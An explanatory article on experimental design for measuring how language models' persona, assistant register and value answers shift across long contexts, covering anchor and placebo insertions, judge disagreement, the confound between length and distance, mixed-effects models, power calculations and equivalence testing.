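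Ding and colleagues branched each of the 57 sessions at ten evenly spaced points and around every compaction, when the agent software replaces older text with a summary. Claude Sonnet 5 answered each coding question three times at each point. Its average gap was 0.165 (95% interval 0.129 to 0.201). Across the sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint, and the average gap was 0.041 smaller in the last third of a session than in the first (0.002 to 0.078). A gradual loss of the assistant persona would have made the gap grow.

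The exact history also made little difference. Replacing the real session with shuffled text from it, or with text from an unrelated session, changed scores by at most 0.02, and neither change was statistically significant. The kind of text did seem to matter, because Claude Code sessions produced about twice as large a gap as Codex CLI sessions in the same model. The model may be imitating the voice of the assistant in the transcript, but the sessions also differ in their users and tasks.

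Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 (−0.074 to 0.019), within the 0.08 margin that Ding and colleagues had set for no meaningful change. So compaction did not reset the register. It may have had little chance to do so, at least in the representative session, because the later branch came 100 steps after each compaction and the summary could have dropped out of the model's input by then.

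In September 2026, after registering their original analysis plans, Ding and colleagues added three newer models. The gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 (the largest in the study), 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1, and only 0.01 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of only 0.04 in the earlier runs, so a newer model in the same family can be much more affected by context.

### The anchor exchange and its placebos

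Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the shift by placing an anchor of four short messages between the session and the probe. In about 78 tokens, the user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and shows it how to answer with a single command. The model's scripted replies acknowledge both.

A structured interruption might have an effect regardless of its content, so the experiment included placebos with the same four-message form but no mention of a persona. One placebo asked for unit conversions. The table shows Claude Sonnet 5's average score in ten sessions.

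| Inserted text | Score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo: headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Anchor's instructions before the session and again before the probe | 2.99 |

The anchor raised the score by 1.37 points, and the unit conversions raised it by 0.46. The remaining 0.91 (0.79 to 1.02) comes from the anchor's content. The anchor, like a late reminder of the clerk's persona, contains the answers to some of the questions, so this effect isn't surprising.

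Ding and colleagues describe the effect as restoring the assistant register, but in some models the anchor went well beyond that. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 after the real session, 1.47 after filler and 3.00 after the anchor. Opus 4.1, which had no gap to close, rose from 0.93 to 2.77. The anchor gave these models a more cautious register than filler did. Ding and colleagues also call it a generic amplifier of compliance.

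The effect lasted as long as the anchor stayed in the context. In Sonnet 4.5, every answer still got the top score after 20 further exchanges, though there were only five answers at each distance. In the larger set of sessions, the anchor still had its advantage over the unit conversions about 100 messages later. The effect of repeating the session's original goal faded.

For output formats that the anchor didn't mention, the placebo (unit conversions) improved compliance about as much as the anchor did. Sonnet 5 followed four such formats in 82.1% of cases with no insertion, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the placebo.

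### Judges, wording and the fixed window

The average gap across the 57 sessions depends on which model scores the answers. Ding and colleagues had five models score the same data. The Sonnet judge gave a gap of 0.166. A GPT judge gave −0.116, which would mean that real sessions made Sonnet 5 slightly more assistant-like than filler did. The consensus of all five was 0.037, about 1% of the scale, and the consensus of Sonnet and GPT alone was not statistically different from zero.

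The disagreement is about a small effect in one model. With every judge, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 had larger gaps than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In the 23-model comparison, a check of 19 models at one position found an average gap of 0.32 whether the judge was Sonnet or GPT-5. Reply length can be measured without a judge, and when four Claude models had to output a single command, their replies were typically 1.5 to 10 times as long after a real session as after filler. The shift in register is therefore probably real for some models, but 0.165 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

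Small samples also made the measured gaps unreliable. Each model in the main comparison gave only one answer per question at each position. At step 8,800, DeepSeek V3's gap was −1.00 with five answers in each context, and both judges agreed on it. With 125 answers in each context, the gap was +0.44 or +0.54, depending on the judge.

The wording next to the question also affects the score. Every question came after a fixed instruction to set the coding task aside for a brief, unrelated question. That instruction fits the real session but makes no sense after pseudo-Latin, which contains no coding task. In a test with Sonnet 4.5 at one position, the instruction lowered the real-session score from 0.92 to 0.66. The gap changed little, from 1.18 without the instruction, as in the worked example, to about 1.1 with it. Nobody has reported the same check for the other 22 models.

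The fixed window is the most serious limitation for a study of position. At each branch point, the main analysis gave the model about 30,000 characters of text instead of the whole session. A branch at step 8,800 came later in the work than one at step 1,300, but its context probably wasn't longer. A flat curve across such branches shows that the stage of the session made little difference, but not that 200,000 tokens of context would have no more effect than 10,000.

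Ding and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with the untruncated text and found a change of 0.01 from the beginning to the end of a session. The 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.18, so the result does not rule out an effect as large as the average gap.

The filler had the same number of characters as the real text but probably a different number of tokens, because pseudo-Latin splits into tokens differently from code and English. All 23 models also read the same transcript, written by a Claude model, so for most of them the study shows how they continue another assistant's session. They might respond differently to a history of their own.

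### Topic at equal depth

A researcher can also hold the number of turns fixed and change the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) did this with an activation probe in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The researchers recorded each model's average activations while it answered as its default self and while it played hundreds of characters, such as a consultant or a ghost. The difference between the default activations and the average across characters is the Assistant Axis, which is used to estimate how close a reply is to the model's usual assistant persona.

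Simulated users then held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing, but moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. All three models showed this pattern, regardless of which of the three user models they talked to. Because the conversations had similar numbers of turns, turn count alone can't explain the difference.

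Lu and colleagues also found that the meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's place on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The latest message therefore seems to matter more than where the model was on the axis before. However, the messages depended on the conversation, and an emotional one may be more likely after ten turns than after one. A value probe is also a user message, so it could shift the model's state too, as Martorell and Bianchi's rating questions did.

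In this study, models stayed near the assistant end of the axis during coding, whereas Ding and colleagues found a shift in coding sessions. Their sessions were far longer, and they measured a register score rather than position on the axis. When they pushed Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the assistant end, its answers did not become more assistant-like, and the register score fell slightly. The axis and the register score are therefore not interchangeable, and neither measures stated values.

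Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave models values questionnaires after equally short chats on different topics, such as chess or a joke, which provides a comparison matched for position and length. Without a persona, the correlation between topics in how a model ranked ten values was 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and 0.73 for Qwen-72B, but 0.47 for LLaMA-2-70B-chat and 0.18 for Qwen-7B. The last two models ranked the values rather differently after chats on different topics.

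These correlations also reflect chance variation, since two conversations on the same topic would not produce identical answers. Repeating the test with conversations on the same topic would show how much of the instability comes from the topic. The models are old, and newer ones may give more stable answers.

### How much of the shift is content

Ding and colleagues included an empty chat in their control runs, which makes it possible to estimate the parts of an apparent position effect within a single study.

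| Comparison | Difference in register score |
|---|---|
| Empty chat and real session | 0.684 |
| Meaningless filler and real session | 0.200 |
| Shuffled text and real session | 0.018 |
| Unrelated session and real session | 0.013 |
| First and last third of a session | 0.041 |

If the first two rows are based on the same answers after real sessions, meaningless text alone accounts for 0.484 of the 0.684 points, or about 70%, and real content accounts for the other 30%. The last row adds nothing to the shift, because the gap was smaller late in the session. A researcher who compared a late answer with one from an empty chat would have measured a shift of 0.684 and might have attributed it to the long session, although a similar shift was present near the start.

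Length may not explain the 70%. The model may have reacted to the strangeness of the pseudo-Latin or to the presence of earlier turns, in which case short filler might have the same effect. The split also varies between models. In Claude Opus 5, real content moved the score by 1.20 points relative to filler, while in GPT-6 Astra it had almost no effect.

For political beliefs, content probably accounts for a larger share of the change, since the answers moved in the direction of the text. Geng and colleagues had no filler condition, so nobody can calculate the percentage. Neither of these two studies placed a persona instruction at different distances from the question, so they don't measure the effect of that distance.

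## Randomised insertion points and the analysis of a position effect

When a researcher compares answers at two depths, the text near the probe usually changes along with the depth. Suppose the planning minutes include a chapter about an officer who hid a mistake, and the chapter ends 15,000 tokens after the persona instruction. If the researcher always asks the honesty question at that point, the question always comes right after the chapter. A hundred more runs would make the result more precise but wouldn't show whether the depth or the chapter caused it.

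### What random insertion achieves

Random insertion means choosing the insertion point by chance in each run. In a single document this helps only partly, because the text at token 15,000 is always the same and every later point has the officer's chapter somewhere before it. If the runs use different documents, or shuffle the chapters each time, any chapter can come just before the probe at any depth, so depth is no longer tied to particular text. Differences between chapters still add noise, but unlike a bias, the noise averages out over many runs.

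The filler also has to be neutral. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of how AI assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, draws its filler turns with a fixed random seed from a library of 20 software and machine-learning tasks. None of these tasks is about the subject of the test questions, so they add little besides depth. For the honesty question, a similar library would leave out any mention of officials who hide mistakes, unless the researcher wants to study the effect of such material.

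Randomising the insertion point can't separate the effect of distance from the persona instruction from the effect of context length. When the instruction is at the start and the model answers each question where it is inserted, distance and length increase together, whichever points are drawn.

### Choosing the depths

Tests of long-context recall hide a fact in filler and ask about it at the end. Most use a fixed set of depths in the context. *U-NIAH* (2025) puts the fact at depths from 10% to 100%, in steps of 10%, in contexts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. *Needle Threading* (2024) also uses steps of 10%, and *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning* (2024) uses five depths from 0% to 100%.

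Evenly spaced insertion points make results easy to read but can miss an early change. Ding and colleagues could place Claude Sonnet 4.6's early shift between steps 5 and 25 because they added eight positions at roughly logarithmic intervals, from step 1 to step 1,500. If they had measured only at each tenth of the same session, the first measurement would have come at about step 964. Martorell and Bianchi's activation probes also showed an early change. The wellbeing score fell by 0.63 standard deviations from turn 1 to turn 10, but by only 0.17 from turn 2 to turn 10.

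Logarithmic spacing puts more points near the start and suits an effect that fades by the same fraction with each doubling of the distance. It leaves wide gaps later, where a model's behaviour may also change abruptly. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% at exactly the 50% mark, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly perfect literal recall at all depths. If a drop appears at only one grid point, its width is unknown.

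Purely random insertion points avoid a fixed grid but can leave gaps. If a researcher draws ten points at random from 32,000 tokens, there is a 52% chance that none falls in the first 2,000. Stratified random insertion prevents this by dividing the depths into bands and drawing one point in each. With bands that double in width, such as 500 to 1,000 tokens, 1,000 to 2,000 and so on up to 32,000, every run has early measurements. Over many documents, the random points also cover the wide bands at the end.

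### At a turn boundary or inside a passage

In a dialogue, a user's question can come only between messages, so an in-place probe always falls at a turn boundary, and these boundaries are unevenly spaced. If a session has ninety short messages and one pasted report of 20,000 tokens, picking a turn at random will almost never test the depths inside the report. The researcher should instead draw a random token position and move it to the nearest boundary. In an agent's session, between a tool call and its result is a poor place for a probe because a user's question doesn't belong there.

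For pasted text, the researcher can cut the document at the chosen point and ask the question there. If the cut falls mid-sentence, the model may react to the unfinished sentence just before the question. Recall tests usually move the insertion to a sentence break, as *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) does. In *U-NIAH*, this made the contexts slightly shorter than their nominal lengths, so the analysis should use the measured depth rather than the planned one.

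The choice matters more for deferred answers, because the document continues after the question. A question in the middle of a paragraph can look like part of the minutes, so the result depends partly on whether the model recognises that the user is asking it. A question is much harder to overlook when it comes between two chapters and in a message of its own.

### Why length and distance can't be fully separated

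The length identity from the start of this article, $L = u + p + d + q + a$, sets a limit that no choice of depths can remove. If the persona instruction, the probe and the text after the probe have fixed lengths, then $L = u + d + c$, where $c = p + q + a$ is a constant. Suppose the score $S$ depends on all three remaining lengths in a straight line:

$$S = \beta_0 + \beta_u u + \beta_d d + \beta_L L$$

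Replacing $L$ with $u + d + c$ gives

$$S = (\beta_0 + \beta_L c) + (\beta_u + \beta_L)\,u + (\beta_d + \beta_L)\,d$$

The data determine the two bracketed sums that multiply $u$ and $d$, but not the three separate slopes. A researcher can add any number $s$ to $\beta_L$, subtract it from $\beta_u$ and $\beta_d$, adjust the constant, and get the same predictions. Varying $a$ as well doesn't separate the slopes, because the identity then links four lengths, of which only three can vary freely.

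Demographers have the same problem when they try to separate the effects of age, period and cohort on health. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* defines these as the effects of getting older, of the calendar year and of being born into a particular generation. A person's birth year is the current year minus their age, so any two of age, period and cohort fix the third. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows that raising the age and cohort slopes by any amount $s$ and lowering the period slope by $s$ leaves the model's fit unchanged.

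Leaving out one of the three variables makes the calculation possible, but assumes that it has no effect. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* describes the consequences this can have in autism research. A study by Keyes kept all three variables and separated their effects by imposing a constraint, but Spiers pointed out that the same method could just as easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

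### Three conditions worked through

In the records clerk example, whose results are invented, the persona instruction takes 300 tokens, the probe takes 40, and the model answers in place. The last 2,000 tokens before the probe are the same in all three conditions.

| Condition | $u$ | $d$ | $L$ | Honesty chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short context | 0 | 2,000 | 2,340 | 95% |
| Long context, instruction at the start | 0 | 30,000 | 30,340 | 75% |
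| Long context, instruction near the end | 28,000 | 2,000 | 30,340 | 88% |

Each comparison mixes two changes:

- From the short context to the long one with the instruction at the start, honesty falls by 20 points. Distance and length both rise by 28,000 tokens.
- From the short context to the long one with the instruction near the end, honesty falls by 7 points. The distance is the same, but there are 28,000 more tokens ahead of the instruction and in the context as a whole.
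- Between the two long contexts, moving the instruction towards the end raises honesty by 13 points. The length is the same, but the distance falls by 28,000 tokens and the text ahead of the instruction grows by 28,000.

The last comparison adds no information, since 13 is the difference between 20 and 7. That leaves two independent results for three unknown effects. The table gives the effects of 28,000 tokens under three assumptions, all of which fit the results perfectly.

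| Assumption | Text ahead of the instruction | Distance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text ahead has no effect | 0 | −13 | −7 |
| Length has no effect | −7 | −20 | 0 |
| Distance has no effect | +13 | 0 | −20 |

The bottom row is hard to believe because it requires text before the instruction to strengthen the instruction. In the models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned, such text weakened it. If neither the preceding text nor the length can raise the score, the loss from distance must be between 13 and 20 points. Assuming only the direction of these effects can therefore give a useful range, even when an exact split is impossible.

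### What recall tests suggest about the assumptions

It seems risky to assume that context length has no effect of its own. In *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024), accuracy on reasoning problems fell as the input grew, wherever the researchers placed the key paragraphs. Length itself is the simplest explanation, although distance and preceding text could each have contributed. *Needle Threading* also found that when models had several facts to retrieve, context length mattered much more than where the facts were.

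*Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) found that commercial models and larger open ones coped fairly well when the relevant text moved through the context. Performance still fluctuated by 20% to 30% as the relevant pieces went from adjacent to evenly spread out. A model also has to connect a persona instruction with a value probe, so the distance between them may also matter.

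*KEEP-Bench* (2026) tested whether evidence survives when software compresses a context. It used 14 arrangements of two blocks of evidence. In twelve of them, the blocks were either next to each other or half a context apart, and the pair was placed at the front, centre or end of the context, in either order. In the other two, the blocks were at opposite ends of the context, so only their order could vary. Distance limits the placement of a persona instruction in the same way, because an instruction 30,000 tokens before the end of a 30,000-token context can only be at the start.

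The effects of position and context length may not be additive. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that, at its training length, a model recalled facts best when they were in the opening. At 768 tokens, beyond that length, recall rose from about 21% for facts in the first tenth of the context to about 42% for facts in the last tenth, so a single slope for distance across both lengths would have described neither correctly.

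The limit applies only to linear effects. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that data can identify the nonlinear parts without any assumption. If the clerk's preference for honesty suddenly drops when the context passes 20,000 tokens, moving the instruction will show whether the drop follows the context length or the distance. A model with $\log d$ and $\log L$ will also produce separate estimates, since logarithms break the exact linear relationship, but how it divides the effect between the two depends on having chosen the right curves.

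### A complete design

The design below tests how well the clerk's ranking of values persists through a long document. All the text is in user messages, so moving the persona instruction doesn't change its message role.

1. Collect 40 documents of at least 32,000 tokens that don't discuss the values under study.
2. Write a persona instruction that ranks twelve pairs of values, such as honesty before kindness. Write a second version with every ranking reversed. Each version should favour the model's usual choice in about half of the pairs, so that neither describes a simply better character.
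3. In each document, draw one random point in each of six bands: 500 to 1,000 tokens, 1,000 to 2,000, and so on up to 32,000. Move each point to the end of a paragraph.
4. At each point, branch the context and ask the twelve value probes on separate copies. Do this with both versions of the instruction.
5. Repeat step 4 with the instruction moved to 500 tokens before the probe, keeping the total length the same.
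6. Give each probe four wordings, made from two phrasings and two orders of the options. Rotate them across documents, but use the same wording for both versions of the instruction at a given point.

The reversed version, which has nearly the same words and length, is the matched baseline at every depth. Both versions mention honesty, so the word's presence can't explain a difference between them. *Memory as a cache* (2026) uses similar reasoning in a recall test. It compares the probability the model assigns to a stored value after the correct key and after a wrong one, because a value becomes more likely just by appearing in the context. That effect was small on average but much larger in some test conditions.

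The design produces 40 × 2 × 2 × 6 × 12 = 11,520 answers. Processing every branch from scratch would take about 95 million tokens, but reusing the shared text reduces this to about 4 million. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) branches dialogues this way. It also reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of sampling an answer, which removes sampling noise. Reading the probabilities works only if the model answers immediately, without writing out its reasoning.

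Behera and colleagues recommend publishing the whole position curve, keeping the distractors fixed, comparing answers question by question, and testing several prompts. Their advice concerns recall, but it applies to value questions with little change.

### The statistical model

Let $y$ be 1 if the model chooses the value that the instruction ranks higher, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $x = \log_2(d/500)$, which is 0 at 500 tokens and rises by 1 with each doubling, up to 6 at 32,000. Let $v$ be ½ for one version of the instruction and −½ for the other. For document $i$ and probe $j$, a mixed-effects logistic model is

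$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = (\beta_0 + b_j + c_i) + (\beta_1 + b'_j + c'_i)\,x + (g_j + g'_j x)\,v$$

$\beta_0$ is how strongly the model follows the instruction at 500 tokens, and $\beta_1$ is the change with each doubling. The random effects $b_j$ and $c_i$ let each probe and each document start higher or lower than average. The interaction between probe and depth, $b'_j$, allows the instruction's effect to decline faster on the honesty question than on a question about loyalty. The $g$ terms describe the model's leaning, which makes it more likely to follow one version of the instruction and less likely to follow the other.

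In an invented example for the honesty question, let the first bracket be 2, the second −0.25, $g_j$ 2 and $g'_j$ 0.

| Distance | Follows "honesty first" | Follows "kindness first" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 95% | 73% |
| 32,000 tokens | 82% | 38% |

The instruction weakens by 1.5 on the log-odds scale in both columns. This produces a 13-point drop when the instruction matches the model's leaning towards honesty and a 35-point drop when it opposes that leaning. A researcher who tested only the honest clerk would see the smaller drop and might conclude that the persona had held up well.

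In R, the lme4 package fits this model with the formula

`follows ~ depth * version + (1 + depth | document) + (1 | document:point) + (1 + depth * version | probe) + (1 | probe:wording)`

The formula adds a term for each insertion point and one for each wording. The insertion-point term accounts for the paragraph just before the probe, which is the same for all answers at that point. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) argues similarly that, when questions come in groups, a term for the group alone leaves out the pairing between answers to the same question.

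*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) fitted a simpler model of this type to right and wrong answers, with random effects for the language model and the test item. Research on human language has long treated questions as random, a practice that *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) traces to papers by Coleman in 1964 and Clark in 1973. Without it, readers can mistake a result about twelve particular questions for a result about values in general.

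*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises adding random slopes, such as $b'_j$, when a condition varies within items, and simplifying only if the software can't fit the model. With twelve probes, the fit may well fail. The design collects only one answer for each combination of document, point, probe, version and placement, so the analysis can't separate an effect specific to one combination from chance. *DEPART* (2026) leaves out its highest-order interaction for the same reason.

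Fitting the model separately for each placement of the instruction gives two slopes. The slope with the instruction at the start combines the effects of distance and length, and the slope with the instruction near the probe combines the effects of length and the text ahead, just as in the three conditions. A straight line in $x$ would also hide a dip in the middle, so the researcher should plot the average for each band next to the fitted line.

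### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher has 50 independent answers at each of two depths, and about half the answers at each depth favour honesty. The standard error of each rate is $\sqrt{0.25/50}$, or 7.1 points, and the standard error of the difference is 10 points. The 95% interval is about ±20 points, so an observed drop of 15 points could easily be due to chance.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning such comparisons. For independent answers it reduces to

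$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of a single answer in the two cells. With a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size), the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. For a 5-point difference near 50%, $n = 7.85 \times 0.5 / 0.05^2$, or about 1,570 answers per cell.

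| Difference to detect | Answers per cell |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 392 |
| 20 points | 98 |
| 28 points | 50 |

Fewer answers are needed when the rates are further from 50%. Telling 92.5% from 87.5% takes about 560 answers per cell. The library *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation and can simulate correlated answers. It also corrects for testing many pairs at once, which a researcher comparing six depths would need.

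Depth sweeps vary widely in their number of trials. *Long Context Transfer from Language to Vision* (2024) ran each combination of depth and length five times, while *Memory as a cache* ran 1,024 trials. With five trials per combination, a model that succeeds 80% of the time will get a perfect score in about a third of them. In a pilot by Ding and colleagues with five answers per context, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a gap of 0.60 at the first step of a session. With 25 answers, the gap was 0.24 and its interval included zero.

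### Why one document isn't enough

Asking the same question 1,570 times in the same document at each depth doesn't give 1,570 independent answers. It measures very precisely how that document's text affects the model, and the next document may affect it differently. Miller's full formula shows the cost:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

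Miller wrote the formula for comparing two models on a set of test questions. Here it compares two depths on a set of documents, so $n$ is the number of documents, $K$ is the number of answers per document at each depth, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true shift across documents. Raising $K$ reduces only the sampling noise. If the shift has a standard deviation of 10 points across documents, detecting an average shift of 5 points requires the following.

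| Answers per document and depth | Documents needed | Total answers per depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| 10 | about 190 | about 1,900 |
| 50 | 63 | 3,150 |
| Unlimited | 32 | unlimited |

With fewer than 32 documents, no amount of resampling is enough. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping can seriously understate the standard error in ordinary tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, equivalent to having one ninth as many independent questions.

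The same arithmetic applies to probes. With the instruction at the start, the complete design has 960 answers in each band, and sampling noise gives the difference between two bands a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the true change also varies across probes with a standard deviation of 10 points, using only twelve probes contributes a standard error of 2.9, and the two combine in quadrature to 3.7. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gives the smallest effect that a study can detect with 80% power as 2.8 standard errors, or about 10 points here. More documents would help a little, but detecting 5 points would take at least 32 probes. A researcher who cares only about these twelve questions can treat them as fixed and drop the error due to variation across probes.

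Setting the sampling temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. The model then gives its most probable answer almost every time, whether that answer's probability is 95% or 60%, so a real shift between the two doesn't show up in the results. Miller advises against using a temperature of zero and gives an example in which it triples the variance between questions.

### When a researcher claims there is no effect

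With 50 answers per cell, most real position effects would not reach statistical significance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) warns that failing to find a difference isn't evidence of equivalence, because a small enough test can't detect anything. To claim that position makes no meaningful difference, a researcher has to choose a margin and show that the effect lies within it.

The usual method is called two one-sided tests. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) states the hypotheses, which reverse the usual ones. The test starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin $\epsilon$, and the data have to refute this:

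$$H_0: |\mu_1 - \mu_2| \ge \epsilon \qquad H_1: |\mu_1 - \mu_2| < \epsilon$$

At the 5% level, an equivalence test passes if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin, a rule that *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) also uses. With a margin of 5 points, a change of −1 passes if its interval runs from −4 to 2. If the interval runs from −12 to 10, the result is inconclusive, even though the change isn't significantly different from zero.

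With 50 answers per cell and rates near 50%, the 90% interval for the difference between two cells is about ±16 points, so the study could not show that the rates are equivalent within any smaller margin, even if the observed rates were identical. With a margin of 5 points and no true difference, 80% power requires about 1,710 independent answers per cell, slightly more than detecting a 5-point difference requires.

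The choice of margin should be justified. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because the gap between its groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* used 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters usually disagree by more than that. For value probes, a pilot could measure how much the answer changes when only the wording changes. If rewording the honesty question moves the result by 6 points, a smaller effect of depth is unlikely to matter in practice.

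The researcher also has to set the margin before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculated its margins from its own data, so it describes them only as bounds on the size of an effect. It calls one result inconclusive because the bound was wider than any margin it could justify.

An average can also pass the test while individual probes shift in opposite directions. A large variance for $b'_j$ would reveal this, so the researcher should report it with the average. When the instruction is at the start, the complete design gives each probe only 80 answers per band. The 90% interval for one probe's change is then about ±13 points, which is too wide to show that position doesn't affect the honesty question in particular.
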